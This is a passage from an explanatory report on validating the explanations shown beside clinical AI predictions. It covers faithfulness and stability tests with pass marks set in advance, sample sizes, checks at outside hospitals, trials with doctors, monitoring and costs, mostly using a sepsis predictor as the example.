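The test depends on how the claim is worded. *XAI-Refine* (2026), on brain-age predictors, requires each check to measure the same relationship that the explanation describes. Because a SHAP value is an average over many combinations of inputs, even a perfectly calculated list could fail the faithfulness claim above. That claim is still reasonable to test, because a doctor who sees an upward arrow beside lactate will probably understand it in roughly that way. If SHAP fails too often, the company could display the results of the replacements instead, since they are quick to calculate for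 20 measurements.

### Fix the versions

Next, the company freezes the software that prepares the data, the predictor, the explanation software, the number of random samples, the comparison patients and the wording on the screen. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* describes a warning system that fetches a patient's measurements, prepares them, makes a prediction and explains it in one operation. A change at any of these steps could alter the list. If the company stores the version numbers with every explanation, an investigator can later reproduce exactly what a doctor saw.

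### Set the pass marks in advance

The company chooses its pass marks before it sees any results, because otherwise it could pick marks that its product happens to meet.

| Test | One explanation fails if | The product passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | An arrow is wrong, or an unlisted measurement moves the score at least 3 points more than a listed one | The whole 95% interval for the failure rate is below 10% |
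| Repeat runs | The five measurements change in more than 1 of 20 runs with different random seeds | The whole interval is below 5% |
| Measurement error | Two or more listed measurements drop out in over 10% of slightly altered copies of the record | The whole interval is below 10% |

The measurement error test counts only copies whose score stays within 3 points of the original's, because a faithful list should change when the prediction does. It replaces measurements that normally move together, such as systolic and diastolic blood pressure, as a pair to avoid creating impossible records.

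The company also needs to know that its faithfulness test can detect a bad explanation. It runs the test on lists of five random measurements and on other patients' lists. If many of these pass, the test is too easy. *Before the Clinic* (2025) recommends a related check that the explanations change when the predictor's parameters or training data change.

The procedure does not require explanation methods to agree, because they measure different things. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, for example, SHAP tended to emphasise laboratory results, while attention (the weights a neural network gives to different parts of its input) sometimes favoured frequently recorded vital signs.

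Plausibility should not decide whether an explanation model passes either, because a faithful explanation of a faulty predictor ought to look odd. Doctors still review a sample of the lists. If a list looks wrong to them but passes the faithfulness test, the company should investigate the predictor.

### Choose the sample size

Suppose the company tests 300 explanations, each from a different patient. The table shows how much the company can conclude from different results, and how much less it can conclude from a subgroup of 40 patients.

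| Failures | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 of 300 | 10% | 7% to 14% |
| 15 of 300 | 5% | 3% to 8% |
| 0 of 300 | 0% | 0% to 1% |
| 4 of 40 | 10% | 4% to 23% |
| 0 of 40 | 0% | 0% to 9% |

When none of n explanations fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7 divided by n. A small sample can therefore miss a pass mark even with no failures. For example, Prenosis compared ImmunoScore results from fresh and frozen blood samples and wanted the lower limit on agreement to be above 90%. In one comparison all 28 results agreed, but the lower limit was 88%, according to the FDA summary republished by Innolitics.

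With 300 explanations and a limit of 10%, the product passes if at most 19 explanations fail. It has a nearly 90% chance of passing if its true failure rate is 5%, and about a 2% chance if the true rate is 10%. A subgroup of 40 passes only if no explanation fails, which has just a 13% chance of happening at a true failure rate of 5%. The company should therefore aim for about 300 patients in every subgroup it wants to make a claim about.

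These figures assume that the explanations are independent, which is why each patient contributes only one. The sepsis predictor in *Development and validation of a machine learning model* runs every hour, so a two-day stay could produce 48 very similar lists. If the company instead took ten explanations from each of 30 patients, and results from the same patient had a correlation of 0.5, the 300 explanations would provide only as much information as about 55 independent ones (300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)). The interval around a 10% failure rate would then run from about 4.5% to 21%.

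### Test the explanation at other hospitals

Suppose 15 of 300 explanations fail the faithfulness test at the hospital that supplied the training data, so the product passes. The company then tests it at a second hospital. The predictor is equally accurate at both, with an AUROC of 0.85, but 30 of 300 explanations fail at the second. The 95% confidence interval for that failure rate runs from 7% to 14%, so the product does not pass there.

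A difference in laboratory practice could cause this. The first hospital measures lactate in almost every patient with suspected sepsis, while the second measures it in only half. When lactate is missing, the software estimates it from the other measurements. The predictor stays accurate because breathing rate and blood pressure carry much of the same information. But breathing rate now affects the score both directly and through the estimated lactate. SHAP attributes the indirect part to lactate, so it understates the effect of breathing rate. The company could fix this by attributing the effect of an estimated value to the measurements used to estimate it, but it would then have to repeat the test on new patients.

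*Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi et al., 2025) tested two heatmap methods on artificial mammograms. When the simulated radiation dose changed, the heatmaps changed noticeably while the predictor's accuracy stayed stable. Hospitals may use different doses, so the same thing could happen when a product moves to a new site.

Song and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-site transportability of an explainable artificial intelligence model*, retrained a predictor of kidney injury at several outside hospitals. Some inputs were important at most of the hospitals, while others mattered at only one or a few. According to Di Martino and Delmastro, the original predictor usually lost accuracy at new hospitals, and the loss generally went with large differences in which inputs were important. The study shows that a hospital that retrains a predictor on its own patients may end up with one that relies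 on different inputs. It does not show that an explanation can fail while accuracy holds, because accuracy fell and the comparison involved retrained predictors.

Methods for external validation still concentrate on accuracy. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) uses a generative model to measure how closely outside patients resemble the intended ones, but leaves interpretability to future work. A company could apply the same idea to explanations by checking whether they fail more often for patients unlike those in the training data.

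The company also reports failure rates by age, sex, ethnicity, ward and number of missing measurements. Suppose the second hospital's sample includes 40 intensive care patients and four of their explanations fail. The true failure rate in intensive care could be 4%, better than at the first hospital, or 23%, much worse. The company has to test more intensive care patients or hide the list on that ward.

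### Test with doctors

An explanation that passes the computer tests is ready to be compared with the score alone in a randomised experiment. The claim of usefulness is about false alarms, so the number of false alarms largely determines how large the experiment must be.

Suppose doctors overrule 40% of false alarms without the list, and the company hopes for 50% with it. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference needs about 390 decisions on false alarms in each group. If each doctor judges eight false alarms, and decisions by the same doctor have a correlation of 0.1, it needs about 660 decisions, or 83 doctors, per group. The company also needs enough correct alerts to rule out a harmful fall in how often doctors follow them. It should show deliberately wrong lists with some of those alerts to measure the harm such lists do.

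If the list doesn't change doctors' decisions, the company can still say it is faithful, but not that it helps. If doctors accept more false alarms with the list than without it, the company should not release it.

### Monitor the explanation and retest after changes

Faithfulness is easier to monitor than accuracy because nobody has to wait for a diagnosis. The hospital can run the replacement test on 300 recent patients every month and investigate if 25 or more explanations fail. If the true failure rate is 5%, this would cause a false alarm in about one month in 100. If the rate doubled to 10%, the hospital would have about an 85% chance of noticing in the first month. It should also track how often each measurement appears on the list and how often values are missing.

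If the list fails but the score is still accurate, the hospital can switch off the list and keep the score, so the software needs a separate switch for each. The FDA rules for sepsis software require companies to have a procedure for telling users how the device is performing, and a company could use the same procedure to tell them why the list has disappeared.

A change to either model calls for new tests, but not always for all of them.

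| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The predictor, including local retraining | All computer tests, at each affected hospital |
| The explanation software or comparison patients | All computer tests |
| Laboratory equipment or the handling of missing data | Faithfulness and measurement error tests |
| The wording or layout of the screen | Tests with doctors |

The company should also repeat the tests with doctors if an update substantially changes the lists or the predictor's errors. Elangovan and Ting argue that unstable explanations matter even when an update leaves accuracy unchanged, because doctors may lose trust when the highlighted evidence changes for the same disease. An update might also make a list more convincing without making it more accurate.

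### Match the evidence to the use

The full procedure would be excessive for an explanation that no clinician sees. Gerdes argues that the need for explanation depends on the stakes, and gives the example of a Danish hospital's opaque system for scoring knee osteoarthritis, which helps prioritise patients referred for MRI scans. How much evidence an explanation needs also depends on the stakes.

| Use of the explanation | Suggested minimum evidence |
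|---|---|
| A developer looking for faults | Explanations change when the predictor is trained on scrambled diagnoses, and the developer checks each suspected fault directly |
| A hospital deciding whether to buy a predictor | Faithfulness and stability on that hospital's patients |
| Optional detail that clinicians can open | The above, plus a test of understanding and regular monitoring |
| A bedside display that supports urgent decisions | The full procedure, including outside hospitals and a comparison with the score alone |

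A hospital should withhold an explanation that fails its faithfulness test, even if doctors like it. If the failures occur mostly in one group of patients, hiding the explanation for that group may be enough, provided the screen shows the reason. An explanation may also be faithful but too unstable to use, for example if several measurements have almost equal effects and their ranking changes with small measurement errors. The screen could then show them as tied.

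An inherently interpretable model is the better choice when it predicts about as well as the complex one. Gerdes argues for this using Occam's razor, which favors the simpler of two equally accurate models. Suppose a short scoring rule predicts sepsis with an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the complex predictor. If the two also have similar calibration and net benefit, the company can use the rule and avoid testing a separate explanation model for faithfulness now and after every update. The rule would still need testing at other hospitals and with doctors.

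### Comparison with published proposals

Lago and colleagues at the FDA propose the closest published equivalent to this procedure. They evaluate consistency first, then plausibility, fidelity and usefulness, and record the results on a scorecard that also lists the explanation's intended users, task and known failures. They set no pass marks, because developers would have to justify different ones for each application. They leave tests with clinicians until last to avoid spending money on explanations that have already failed.

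The sepsis procedure also involves clinicians last, but it measures an explanation's faithfulness without first requiring it to pass a plausibility test. A developer following Lago and colleagues' order could discard an odd-looking explanation before discovering that it accurately described a flawed predictor. Testing faithfulness first avoids this and may be cheaper, because it does not require experts to mark the images.

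In their 2026 recommendations for computational pathology, Innani and colleagues want regulators to require more validation for riskier uses. Visual inspection might be enough for low-risk uses such as pre-screening slides. Moderate-risk uses would need numerical measures of faithfulness, and high-risk uses would need several validation methods and tests at different sites. They also distinguish stages of adoption, and do not require numerical measures of faithfulness in early pilot studies. That is reasonable if pathologists in the pilot do not use the heatmaps to make decisions about patients, but harder to justify if they do.

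Detailed explanation methods can make a prediction take 10 to 100 times as long, while fast ones such as Grad-CAM typically add less than 10%. Innani and colleagues therefore recommend using the slow methods during development, storing the results as evidence, and showing pathologists only the fast heatmaps. But evidence that a slow method is faithful does not show that a fast one is. The developer should run slow tests on the fast heatmaps too, for instance by blurring the regions that Grad-CAM highlights and measuring the effect on the prediction.

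Innani and colleagues also cite a panel of 37 experts on AI-based cancer tests, which classed performance and generalisability as essential but explainability as only recommended. A company could therefore leave out the explanation, but this classification does not justify displaying an untested one.

### Cost and who should pay

The computer tests are quick to run for a sepsis predictor. Replacing each of 20 measurements with values from 100 comparison patients, for 300 patients, takes 600,000 predictions, or ten minutes of computing at a thousandth of a second each. Preparing the data at each outside hospital would take much longer. The tests also take longer in pathology, because the most detailed methods often need hours per slide. At two hours each, 300 slides would need 600 hours of processing.

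Doctors' time is another large expense. If 166 doctors each spent an hour on the experiment at $150 an hour, their time would cost about $25,000, not counting recruitment and analysis. This is a modest sum for a product used in hundreds of hospitals, but it could be too much for a university team that wants to share a predictor for free. Such a team could release the score without the explanation.

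The company should pay for the main validation, since it chose to display the explanation and profits from the product. It also has an interest in a good result, so it should register its pass marks in advance and let outside researchers analyse the data. Each hospital has to check the explanation on its own patients, but the company could supply the testing software and include the cost in the contract. Otherwise, small hospitals would be least able to check whether the explanations work for their patients.

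Innani and colleagues propose a public collection of pathology slides from many institutions and scanners, with expert markings and standard measures of faithfulness and stability. Public funding would make sense because every developer could use the collection, and no single company has much reason to build it for its competitors. It would make products easier to compare, but each hospital would still need to run its own tests.
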